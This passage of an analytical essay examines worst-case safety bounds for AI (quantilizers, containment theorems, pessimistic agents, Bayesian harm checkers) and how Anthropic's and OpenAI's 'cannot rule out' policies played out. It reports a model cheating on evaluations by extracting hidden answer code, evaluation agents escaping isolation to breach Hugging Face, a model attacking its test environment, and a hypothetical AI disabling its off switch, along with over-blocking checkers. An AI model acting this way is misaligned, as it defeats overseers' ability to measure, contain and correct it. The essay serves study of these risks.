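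The weak version does not establish how capable a system can safely be. If one goal becomes lethal at ten times human ability and another at a billion times, the weak version is true of both and gives a designer no reason to prefer the second. It also does not help her compare restrictions, since weak and strong ones both fail against an agent with no limits. The quantitative version would give her something like a stability radius, but nobody has worked it out.

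Most of the paper is about what a model must contain before we can use it to test the argument. The table lists the main conditions, each with an example of a model that fails it.

| What the model needs | A model that fails |
|---|---|
| Ideas such as "harm" must be built up from simpler things | A game with two actions labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The agent can take almost anything apart | Gather Town, a virtual conference venue full of inert objects |
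| Some outcomes represent human extinction | Coast Runners, a boat-racing game in which the worst outcome is a crash |
| There is at least one way around restrictions | A model of Earth built inside the game Minecraft |
| Somebody tried to make it accurate | Chess, as a model of a medieval war |

To prove anything, researchers would also have to find near-optimal strategies in the model, and each condition makes that harder. The alternative is to experiment, which may require building increasingly powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues conclude that current scientific methods might be unable to detect the danger, if it is real.

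This pessimism applies to the argument as a whole. They also suggest splitting the argument into smaller problems that simpler models can handle, and most of a designer's problems are already smaller ones. For example, she can ask whether a particular lock holds against an agent with particular tools without first defining happiness.

### The containment theorem

An apparently stronger result comes from the theory of computation. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016) prove that no procedure can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will harm humans. They conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle.

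The proof relies on a famous result by Alan Turing and Alonzo Church. A program *halts* if it eventually stops, and no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether it will halt. (If one could, a programmer could write a program that consults it about itself and then does the opposite of what it predicts.)

Now take any program *T* with input *I*, and write a new program that does two things in order:

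1. Run *T* on *I*, with no connection to the outside world.
2. Carry out an action that harms humans.

The new program reaches the second step only if *T* halts. A perfect harm checker would therefore also be a perfect halting checker, which is impossible. To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and can take at least one harmful action.

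The mathematics is sound, but the proof hardly uses the machine's intelligence. An ordinary phone that could run any program and do one harmful thing would meet the same conditions. The paper acknowledges that nobody can prove a phone app won't trigger events that lead to nuclear war, and that people use phones anyway, but it doubts that anyone could assume the same practical safety for a superintelligence. That doubt may well be right, but the theorem doesn't support it, because the theorem applies equally to both machines.

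The theorem also concerns a checker that must be right about *every* program, whereas a developer only needs to be right about the one she runs, and she can choose one that is easy to check. Whether an arbitrary program adds numbers correctly is undecidable too, yet programmers can prove that a particular adding routine works. Researchers in Australia wrote seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, with verification in mind, and in 2009 they completed a machine-checked proof that it meets its specification.

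Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They write that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those in train scheduling, while a superintelligence would take the state of the world as its input. They argue that anyone who wants help with epidemics or climate change cannot accept such restrictions. This is a practical objection rather than a consequence of the theorem, and it is somewhat persuasive. The seL4 proof took roughly 20 person-years, and nobody writes a neural network with billions of parameters line by line to make it verifiable.

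Their own illustration supports both sides. A *busy beaver* is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible before halting, and no general method can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known example with five internal states ran for 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 other programs of that size remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved all of them and proved that no program of that size could beat the best known example. So people can sometimes settle a limited class of programs even when the general problem is undecidable. But the proof came 35 years after that example was found in 1989, and it covered only tiny programs.

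A developer can also settle for a cautious checker, which approves only programs it can prove harmless and rejects the rest. This does not contradict the theorem, because the paper defines containment as stopping the machine when it would do harm and allowing it to act otherwise, which requires an exact checker. A cautious checker must reject infinitely many harmless programs, since if it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of them would make it exact. It is useful only if it approves a program that somebody wants to run. Control engineers accept the same compromise when they rely on an upper bound on *μ*.

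Even so, the developer would need a formal definition of harm. The theorem assumes that the harmful action is already defined, like the button labelled "harm" in Kovarik and colleagues' first example. In that respect, it makes containment look easier than it is.

### What an unlimited model can still show

Yudkowsky has defended studying agents with unlimited computing power, a method he calls unbounded analysis. He argues that if people can't solve a problem even with unlimited computing power, they are still confused about what they are trying to do. One of his examples is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each move does not determine the next, as the steps of a calculation do. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a machine with unlimited time could play perfectly by searching every continuation to the end. No computer could carry out the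 full search, but Shannon had shown what the problem was, and practical programs could then approximate the answer.

The method can show, before anything is built, that a design would fail even with unlimited computing power. Suppose an AI's only goal is to fetch coffee, and its makers rely on an off switch. An ideal optimizer would disable the switch, if it could, whenever being switched off would make the coffee less likely to arrive. The problem lies in the goal, so more computing power wouldn't remove it.

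Failing against an unlimited agent doesn't prove that a design is bad in practice. Such an agent could break Diffie and Hellman's scheme, but the scheme still protected real messages.

Some protections hold even against an ideal optimizer. In a one-time pad, the sender adds a random key to the message. If the message is a three-digit number, she adds a random three-digit number and keeps the last three digits of the sum. An eavesdropper who sees 417 learns nothing about the message, however clever he is, because for each possible message from 000 to 999, exactly one key would have produced 417.

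A worst-case bound can be informative even when it covers an ideal optimizer. If a bank picks a four-digit PIN at random and the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief who has only the card has at most a 3 in 10,000 chance of guessing the PIN, however capable he is. Changing the design changes the bound, and a six-digit PIN lowers it to 3 in a million.

Unlimited reasoning alone doesn't make a bound vacuous. The PIN works against a thief with unlimited intellect because his actions and information are limited. But the bound may fail if the thief can do something the designer didn't list. A real thief could watch the owner type the number or bribe someone at the bank, and the fourth step of Kovarik and colleagues' argument is that there are always more such options than the designer has thought of.

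### Limits on any optimizer

Physical and computational limits may substitute for the constraints that the designer left out. Nothing travels faster than light, chaotic systems are unpredictable, and some calculations take too long for any computer. Unlike an omnipotent agent, a real one is subject to these limits however intelligent it is.

In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. Weather forecasts are better than historical averages for only about ten days. If errors double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more accurately adds about 20 days to the forecast. Each further thousandfold improvement is harder to achieve and adds only another 20 days. If human behaviour is partly chaotic, even a superintelligence could not plan someone's life in detail years ahead.

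An optimizer can often get what it wants without predicting a chaotic system far in advance. A good pinball player can't foresee where the ball will be in a minute, but tries to keep it where the flippers can control it. Similarly, people can't forecast next month's weather, but they build roofs. If nobody else is pushing back, an agent that keeps observing and correcting may even find a sensitive system easier to steer, because small pushes have large effects. Chaos therefore limits long plans that depend on exact foresight much more than it limits plans that use feedback.

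Computational complexity has a similar weakness as a safeguard. As ONERA found with *μ*, a problem can be intractable in the worst case but manageable in the cases that matter. An attacker can also use any solution that works and rarely needs the best one.

Physics gives firmer numbers. At room temperature a conventional computer must spend at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules to erase one bit. If it erases one bit for every key it tries, then trying all the keys of a 128-bit cipher takes at least three days of the world's electricity. For a 256-bit cipher it takes about 3 × 10³⁶ years of it. (Computers that avoid erasing bits could in theory use less energy, and a quantum search would need only about the square root of the number of steps.)

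A cipher designer can use the physical limit on computation because each extra key bit doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the designer's. Most safeguards don't give the defender this advantage. Doubling a guard's alertness doesn't make bribery vastly harder, and a thief who copies the key from a laptop needs hardly any energy. For most kinds of harm, the physical limits are correct but so far above what an attacker needs that the bound is effectively vacuous.

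### Where optimization turns harmful

These limits concern how capable an agent could be. To use the quantitative version of Goodhart's law, the designer needs to know how much optimization is too much.

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know in advance whether raising the score that training rewards will remain worthwhile. They draw on recent mathematical work showing that the outcome depends on the gap between that score and what the developer wants. If extreme values of the gap are rarer than extreme values of what the developer wants, raising the score remains worthwhile. If they are more common, raising it becomes useless or harmful, because the highest scores increasingly come from scoring errors.

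Suppose the true values of a large number of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each plan's score is accurate, except that one plan in a thousand has a flaw that gives it a score of 50. An agent picks at random from the plans with the highest scores.

| Plans the agent picks from | Average true value if flawed plans are worth 0 | Average true value if flawed plans are worth −50 |
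|---|---|---|
| All of them | 0 | −0.05 |
| Top 10% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Top 1% | 2.4 | −2.6 |
| Top 0.1% | 0 | −50 |

A developer who tried the top 10% would see a clear improvement and get little warning that the top 1% could be disastrous. The turning point depends on how common and how bad the flawed plans are, and she knows neither. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Garrabrant and Abram Demski, similarly argues that different failures of this kind tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, and that those involving an adversary are the hardest to observe early.

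Maier and colleagues think the harmful case is a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along any dimension the score leaves out. The underlying theorems don't prove this, since they cover only particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues conclude that developers need a principled limit on optimization, which they could impose by stopping training early to leave a safety margin or by restricting the model's capacity.

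But their main premise makes this recommendation hard to follow. If nobody can locate the breaking point, nobody can tell whether a given limit lies below it, or by how much. An aircraft designer can start from a known limit load and multiply it by 1.5. The developer also needs a quantity she can estimate, and one proposal is to use the harm done by a source of actions she already trusts.

### Quantilizers

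Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, an agent that optimizes to an adjustable degree. It starts from a *base distribution* of actions, such as the actions that people would take in its place. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal and picks one at random from the top fraction *q* (the top 10% if *q* = 0.1). With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it approaches an ideal optimizer.

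Taylor's bound follows in two lines. Let *γ*(*a*) be the probability of action *a* under the base distribution and *Q*(*a*) its probability under the quantilizer. By discarding all but a fraction *q* of the distribution, the quantilizer makes the remaining actions at most 1/*q* times as likely as before, so

*Q*(*a*) ≤ *γ*(*a*)/*q*.

Let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

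expected harm from the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm from the base distribution.

The developer doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or why. If people in the same position cause a catastrophe one time in a million, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 does so at most one time in 10,000. With *q* = 0.000001 the bound is 1, which is vacuous.

The bound is exact when every harmful action is among the top scorers, as in the last example. There the expected harm from flawed plans is 0.05 under the base distribution, and 0.5, 5 and 50 when the agent picks from the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%. If harm is unrelated to the score, the quantilizer is no more dangerous than the people it copies. The slack factor is therefore 1 in the first case and 1/*q* in the second, and a developer who knows something about how harm relates to the score can use that knowledge to choose a smaller *q*.

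According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of the work, no other strategy that keeps harm this low does better at the goal. This is because a guarantee covering every possible harm must cover the case where a single action causes all of it. The guarantee therefore caps each action's probability at *γ*(*a*)/*q*, and the agent does best by giving the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap allows.

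#### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens quickly when the agent makes a series of choices. Suppose a safe has a six-digit code and the base distribution is uniform over digits, so six digits drawn from it open the safe one time in a million. An agent that knows the code and picks each digit from the top 10% will always open the safe, because the top 10% of ten digits is the one correct digit. Yet no single choice was more than ten times as likely as before. The factor for *n* successive choices is (1/*q*)ⁿ, which here is 10⁶.

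A developer can avoid this by applying the quantilizer once to the whole sequence. The agent then picks from the best 100,000 codes out of a million, and opens the safe one time in 100,000. But it gives up most of its ability to choose well at each step. If the developer knows that the harms from each choice simply add up, she can keep applying the quantilizer at each step, and the total harm stays within 1/*q* times the base amount. Like Doyle's structured analysis, this replaces a huge bound with a modest one by using a fact about how the parts interact, but an intelligent agent might make that fact false.

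#### Trusting the base distribution

A quantilizer's bound is a multiple of the base distribution's catastrophe rate, so it is only as good as the estimate of that rate. To show with 95% confidence that a base distribution causes catastrophes less than once in a million actions, a developer would have to observe about three million actions without a catastrophe. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to taking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, then raises the question of where trusted distributions come from.

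MIRI also notes that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have either very high or very low value. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) makes the reason precise. He divides an action's true value into the part the designer wrote down and a hidden part, and assumes that the human demonstrations are acceptable on average in the hidden part.

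Suppose half of the ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 1,000 and the other half have a hidden harm of 1,000. If people take both kinds equally often, the hidden effects average to zero. A quantilizer that picks from the top half of actions, ranked by the written score, might pick only the harmful ones. Carey proves that quantilization gives the best guarantee when hidden benefits are limited. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits aren't, either pure imitation or full optimization has a better guarantee than quantilization. If neither is limited, only imitation has a guarantee.

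Carey tested this in three simulated tasks, giving the agents a misleading score in each. In one, a hopper was supposed to move forwards, but the score rewarded leaning forwards, and the full optimizer leaned until it fell over. The full optimizer also exploited the score in the other two tasks, and the quantilizers did better than it in all three.

Quantilizers did less well against simple imitation. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 clearly beat the imitator in the hopper task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two. One of those two, a pinball game, was the only task in which the theory gave quantilizers a guarantee. Carey suggests that errors in learning from a limited number of demonstrations may undermine the guarantee in practice. It is hard to conclude more from three toy tasks than that full optimization was the worst choice.

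Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects this kind of limit, arguing that weaker optimization would restrict all of an agent's planning and execution and so lose too much performance to be worthwhile. It describes a narrower restriction, which limits how far ahead training rewards the agent for planning. Suppose an AI writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it for passing the tests, it can learn to write easy ones. If an overseer instead judges the tests when the AI submits them, and nothing that happens later affects that reward, the AI gains nothing by making them easy. The paper reports that Farquhar and colleagues (2025) used this method to avoid multi-step cheating by language models. The method has no bound like Taylor's, but it restricts only the ability that the cheating needs.

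### Pessimistic agents

A quantilizer is cautious because it stays close to ordinary behaviour, whatever the world is like. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that chooses its policy by the maximin rule. The agent's uncertainty set contains *world-models*, each a complete hypothesis about what the agent's actions lead to, and a single number determines the size of the set.

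Suppose the agent includes models in order of plausibility until together they hold a chosen share of the probability. It can take a familiar action worth 5 or a new one. One model, with 99.9% of the probability, predicts a reward of 10 for the new action. Another, with 0.1%, predicts −1,000. If the chosen share is 99%, the agent includes only the first model and tries the new action. If the share is 99.95%, it must also include the second model, so it takes the familiar action.

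A very pessimistic agent might find, for every action it could take, a model in which that action is disastrous, and its bounds would then be vacuous. Cohen and Hutter address this by letting the agent defer to a mentor, such as a human. Watching the mentor act safely gives the agent evidence against models in which those actions are disastrous, so fewer such models remain plausible. They prove that the agent's performance eventually at least matches the mentor's, while the chance that it defers falls to zero. This result is better than the no-free-lunch theorem might suggest, and it is possible because the mentor supplies knowledge the agent couldn't safely get for itself.

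Cohen and Hutter also prove that, given an assumption about the models the agent considers, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an "unprecedented event", even if its designers can't specify which events they fear. But good events can be unprecedented too, and an untried cure looks much the same to this agent as an untried poison. The agent is also an idealization. Cohen and Hutter stress that making an agent cautious is hard even with arbitrary computing power, so their result is an example of analysis that assumes unlimited computing power and produces a design as well as an objection.

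### Bounds on the probability of harm

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, including Cohen, apply a similar idea to a separate system that checks an agent's actions. They assume that the checker has a list of theories about the world, one of which is true, and that it updates their probabilities as data arrive. The checker has to bound the probability of harm that the true theory assigns to an action, without knowing which theory is true.

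Data that come from the true theory seldom count heavily against it. If the checker gave it a probability of *p\** at the start, then with probability at least 1 − *δ* its probability never falls below *δp\**. Let *w*ᵢ be the current probability of theory *i*, and *h*ᵢ the probability of harm that it predicts. Since the true theory is on the list, its own *w* × *h* can't exceed the largest on the list, and its *w* is at least *δp\**. Dividing gives

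true probability of harm ≤ (largest *w*ᵢ*h*ᵢ on the list) / (*δp\**).

This bound holds at all times and for all actions at once, but it can be extremely loose. Suppose the list has 1,000 theories that start out equally likely, and the checker accepts a 1% chance that the guarantee fails. Then *δp\** is 0.00001, so the checker multiplies by 100,000. Even once the data make it certain of the true theory, an action with a real risk of one in a million gets a bound of 10%. More data can't tighten this bound, and any action with a real risk of one in 100,000 or more gets a vacuous one.

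A second bound in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* removes this floor. The checker keeps only the theories above a plausibility cut-off, which is set below *δp\** so that the true theory probably stays in. It then takes the highest probability of harm that any of them predicts. As data push the false theories below the cut-off, the bound falls towards the real risk. In the example, the slack factor falls from 100,000 towards 1.

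Early on, though, the second bound can be just as obstructive. The cut-off is just under 0.00001, so a theory with a probability of 1 in 50,000 stays on the list, and if it predicts certain harm, the bound is 1. If every useful action is harmful according to at least one theory on the list, the checker may block them all. It can learn to allow them only if someone can gather evidence against those theories without taking the blocked actions.

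Both bounds fail if the true theory isn't on the list, which is a good reason to make the list long. But with a million theories instead of 1,000, *p\** is a thousand times smaller. The first bound's multiplier then becomes 100 million, and a theory needs only a thousandth as much plausibility to block an action under the second.

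## AI safety thresholds and the standard of ruling out danger

Bengio and colleagues' checker blocks an action if any plausible theory predicts harm. AI developers have adopted a similar rule for whole models, with people doing the checking. A company names a dangerous capability in advance, then applies extra safeguards to each new model unless it can show that the model lacks that capability.

### Safeguards by default

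Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, set out such a rule in detail in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025). One of the policy's thresholds, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

To keep a model under ordinary safeguards, Anthropic had to map the most likely routes to that harm and produce strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. Its testers had to try as hard as a realistic attacker would, using versions of the model without safety training. The company also had to forecast whether the results would get worse before the next round of tests. If it could not make this case, it would "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold".

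The rule deliberately treats the two possible mistakes differently. Guarding a harmless model costs money and annoys some users, whereas releasing a dangerous one could kill many people. Anthropic predicted in a footnote that there might be a long period when it could not rule out the risk, even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined that the model needed them. Opus 4 had done clearly better than its predecessor on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it different in kind from any model they had tried. But the tests were still useful for distinguishing between models, since Claude Sonnet 4, from the same generation, improved more modestly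 and did not come near the threshold.

The first version of the policy, in 2023, also had something like a safety factor. Tests had to detect that a model was approaching a threshold while it was still a factor of six below it in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. Anthropic dropped this buffer in October 2024 because, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict how large it should be. Nobody could estimate how much effective compute separated a given model from CBRN-3 in the way that engineers can estimate an aircraft's limit load.

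### When harmless models pass too

A test for ruling out danger works well as long as most harmless models fail it. Suppose one in five new models could really help a novice build a weapon, and evaluators give every model a biology exam that all the dangerous ones pass, so failing it rules out this danger.

| Harmless models that pass | Models the exam clears | Chance that a model which passes is dangerous |
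|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72% | 71% |
| 95% | 4% | 21% |

The share of dangerous models is the same in both rows, but in the second row the harmless models have learned more biology. Failing the test still proves a model safe, but hardly any model fails, and passing raises the estimated probability that a model is dangerous only from 20% to 21%. A company that follows the rule will put safeguards on 96% of its models without knowing which fifth of those models need them.

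When Anthropic announced a rewritten policy in February 2026, it described much the same situation as a "zone of ambiguity" (Anthropic, 2026). Its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. As with any worst-case bound, a designer can change the model to see whether the verdict changes, and she will now usually find that it doesn't.

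The rule lets a company act without settling whether its model is dangerous, but it doesn't help the company persuade anyone else to act. Anthropic had hoped that governments and other developers would agree to act when a model crossed a threshold, but it found that its own uncertainty made a weak case for action across the industry. A government deciding whether to bind every developer will want stronger evidence of danger than a company's failure to rule it out.

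Anthropic had the same trouble with a threshold for AI research. On 10 February 2026, it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company (Anthropic, 2026). But it wrote that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway. In July it was still revising a newer version of the threshold, which it said had "proven difficult to operationalize".

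### Nine successes in a laboratory

Anthropic also said that it had supported a large wet-lab trial, in which people handle real cells and chemicals, and that the results were ambiguous. It did not name the trial, but the largest published one shows how such a trial can produce ambiguous results. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The novices worked alone and without instructions on tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and about half, chosen at random, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off.

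Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to give much reassurance. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. A trial would need roughly 500 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6%.

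Other results pointed mildly towards danger. In the cell culture task, 69% of participants with AI models succeeded, against 55% of those without. The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that the models multiply the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Whether this result rules out danger depends on how much help counts as dangerous. It is fairly reassuring, at least for these models and these novices, if only a tripling would matter, but not if a 50% increase would. Anthropic's threshold refers only to "significantly" helping, so even a much larger trial might not have settled the question.

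The trial also measured typical users, whereas a standard for ruling out danger has to cover an attacker who learns to use a model well. About 40% of the participants with access to AI models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of worst-case risk. The models were also out of date by the time the results appeared in February 2026.

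### Three readings of one model

Tests that run on computers are much faster, but a capable model can find ways to cheat on them. In June 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time (METR, 2026). The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended mostly on how METR scored the cheating.

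| Cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The upper end of the middle interval is about five and a half years of full-time work. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the spread to a scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

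METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, because other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That judgement seems reasonable, but OpenAI supplied those scores, and a trend is a poor predictor of a sudden jump in ability, which a direct measurement should catch.

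METR also found the misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because a model that cheats openly gives its makers a chance to catch it, and OpenAI had caught and reported several incidents. METR said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. In that case, a clean result would be as hard to interpret as a pass in the biology exam.

### From "cannot rule out" to Critical

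OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a High and a Critical level for several kinds of danger, including cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* rated the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex below High for cybersecurity. In February 2026, the company treated the next version, GPT-5.3-Codex, as High. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* gives the familiar reason that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left out this distinction when he called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits" High (Fortune, 2026).

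On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out the Critical level for its next model, Astra. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

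Twenty-five days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) rated the model Critical on positive evidence. Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did well and also used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also produced working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

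A working attack is a demonstrated bad case, and testers can run one on a copy of real software without hurting anybody. The equivalent test in biology would be to have a novice make a dangerous pathogen, which no responsible tester would attempt. This difference probably explains much of why OpenAI could resolve its doubt in weeks while Anthropic's lasted for months. OpenAI still had to use some judgement, because the first definition refers to "many" systems and the expert assessments it describes cover one browser and one operating system.

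After OpenAI called Astra Critical, it had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. In its tests of requests designed to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5%, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI adds other safeguards, such as automated filters and monitoring of suspicious accounts. The refusal rate alone is therefore a poor guide to how often a determined attacker would succeed.

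OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient as a whole, and its *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use Astra for advanced security work. OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work too, including defensive security.

### Agents that were not isolated

Precautions can also be too weak, as OpenAI's were in July 2026. Agents in a cyber evaluation called ExploitGym broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says the evaluation asks agents to develop working attacks, but the test environment failed to contain them.

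Isolation, like the bank's random PIN, can limit even a very clever agent, but only if the designer has listed every action the agent can take. These agents had actions that the designer had not listed, so the incident is a stronger argument for pessimism about barriers than for pessimism about what every new model can do.

It also shows that the ruling-out standard can make testing a model more dangerous than ordinary use. To show that a model lacks a skill, testers have to remove the safeguards that might hide it. Based on later tests, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack, which implies that they were not fully in force during the evaluation.

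OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) linked the incident and the early evidence about Astra to a push for stronger monitoring, alignment and containment. The company paused some frontier training for two weeks while it improved isolation and monitoring. It delayed some larger runs for longer and restarted the largest on 28 August.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to build a trap, in which a model could attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra may be OpenAI's most aligned model to date, as the company says, but it would also have scored zero if it had recognized the trap. Evidence from inside the company, such as records of the model's reasoning during ordinary work, might distinguish between these explanations better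 than another trap.

### What caution cost

Anthropic says it introduced ASL-3 at reasonable cost. It used more than 100 security controls and expected about 5–10% of its employees to do security and related work. Automated filters scanned the model's conversations for help with biological weapons. These filters added what Anthropic called "moderate" computing costs and occasionally blocked legitimate questions. The company didn't publish a total cost, so outsiders can't check whether it was reasonable.

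The safeguards were practical partly because they were narrow. Experts had told Anthropic that someone trying to build a weapon would need a model's help repeatedly over a long period. The company therefore concentrated on stopping techniques that reliably defeat its filters across many questions, and did not try to block every dangerous fact. Robust control uses structure in the same way to make an uncertainty set smaller, and in both cases the protection depends on the assumed structure being correct. If one short answer could supply the missing step, these safeguards might let it through.

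OpenAI similarly limited the burden of its safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, monitors sent high-risk requests to a less capable model, and the company expected this to affect a very small share of traffic.

Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND that describes SL5, its top security standard, as "currently not possible". SL5 is meant to stop the most capable state hackers from stealing a model. If a policy required it, no model could be released, so the requirement would be a vacuous bound of the infeasible kind. But Anthropic never adopted SL5 as a requirement. It left its own higher safety levels largely undefined, and its 2026 recommendations for the most dangerous capabilities call for security roughly at SL4, one level lower.

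#### The pledge to pause

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic could not protect a model to the ASL-3 security standard, it would pause training any equally capable model until it could. The February 2026 rewrite dropped this unconditional commitment. Anthropic gave three reasons: the zone of ambiguity, a political climate hostile to regulation, and requirements that one company could hardly meet alone. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

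In the rewritten policy, Anthropic also argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research, and the world could end up less safe. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe and its rivals together add 4. If the careful developer pauses, its 1 point disappears, so the overall risk rises only if the rivals come to add more than 5 points. Anthropic gives no estimate of this kind and says the situation has not yet arisen.

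The developer still promises to delay in some cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay as needed to match those measures. It also says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

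Critics had accused Anthropic of weakening its promises before the 2026 change. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* appeared in May 2025, two months after the company dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. A more serious objection to the 2026 change is that the new policy contains no firm commitment for a close race with careless rivals, when a promise to pause matters most. If every developer reasons as Anthropic does, none will stop, even if all would prefer that everyone did. Anthropic agrees that this is a collective action problem and looks to regulation to solve it. Its critics can answer that regulators are less likely to act if the most cautious company has shown it will continue developing without regulation.

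### Four views of precaution

The precautionary principle is, roughly, that people should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein objects that its strong form forbids every option, and his objection applies to any rule that would ban a release whenever catastrophe was possible. Withholding Astra also has risks, because it would deny defenders a tool for finding flaws before attackers do, and a developer that paused alone might leave development to careless rivals. The objection largely does not apply to the ASL-3 rule, because the filter and better security it required carry no comparable danger.

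Sven Ove Hansson, whose defence of safety factors appeared earlier, has also examined arguments that rest only on the possibility of harm. In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2004), an essay on nanotechnology, he proposed asking whether an opposite effect is just as plausible and whether the harm might equally well come about in another way. If the answer to either question is yes, the mere possibility of harm gives little reason to choose one course over another.

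Developers have usually had evidence for saying "cannot rule out", even though the phrase sounds like an argument of this kind. Anthropic had test scores and outside testers' reports for Opus 4, and OpenAI eventually had working attacks. Anthropic's argument against pausing alone, which is that a pause *could* make the world less safe, looks more vulnerable. The opposite is also plausible, because a pause might prompt governments or competitors to act. By Anthropic's own account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, which is some evidence of such influence, but copying a framework is much easier for a competitor than stopping work.

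In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defends the maximin rule only when four conditions hold. He takes the first three from John Rawls and adds the fourth so that far-fetched disasters don't determine the choice.

| Condition for using maximin | ASL-3 safeguards for Opus 4 | Pausing alone |
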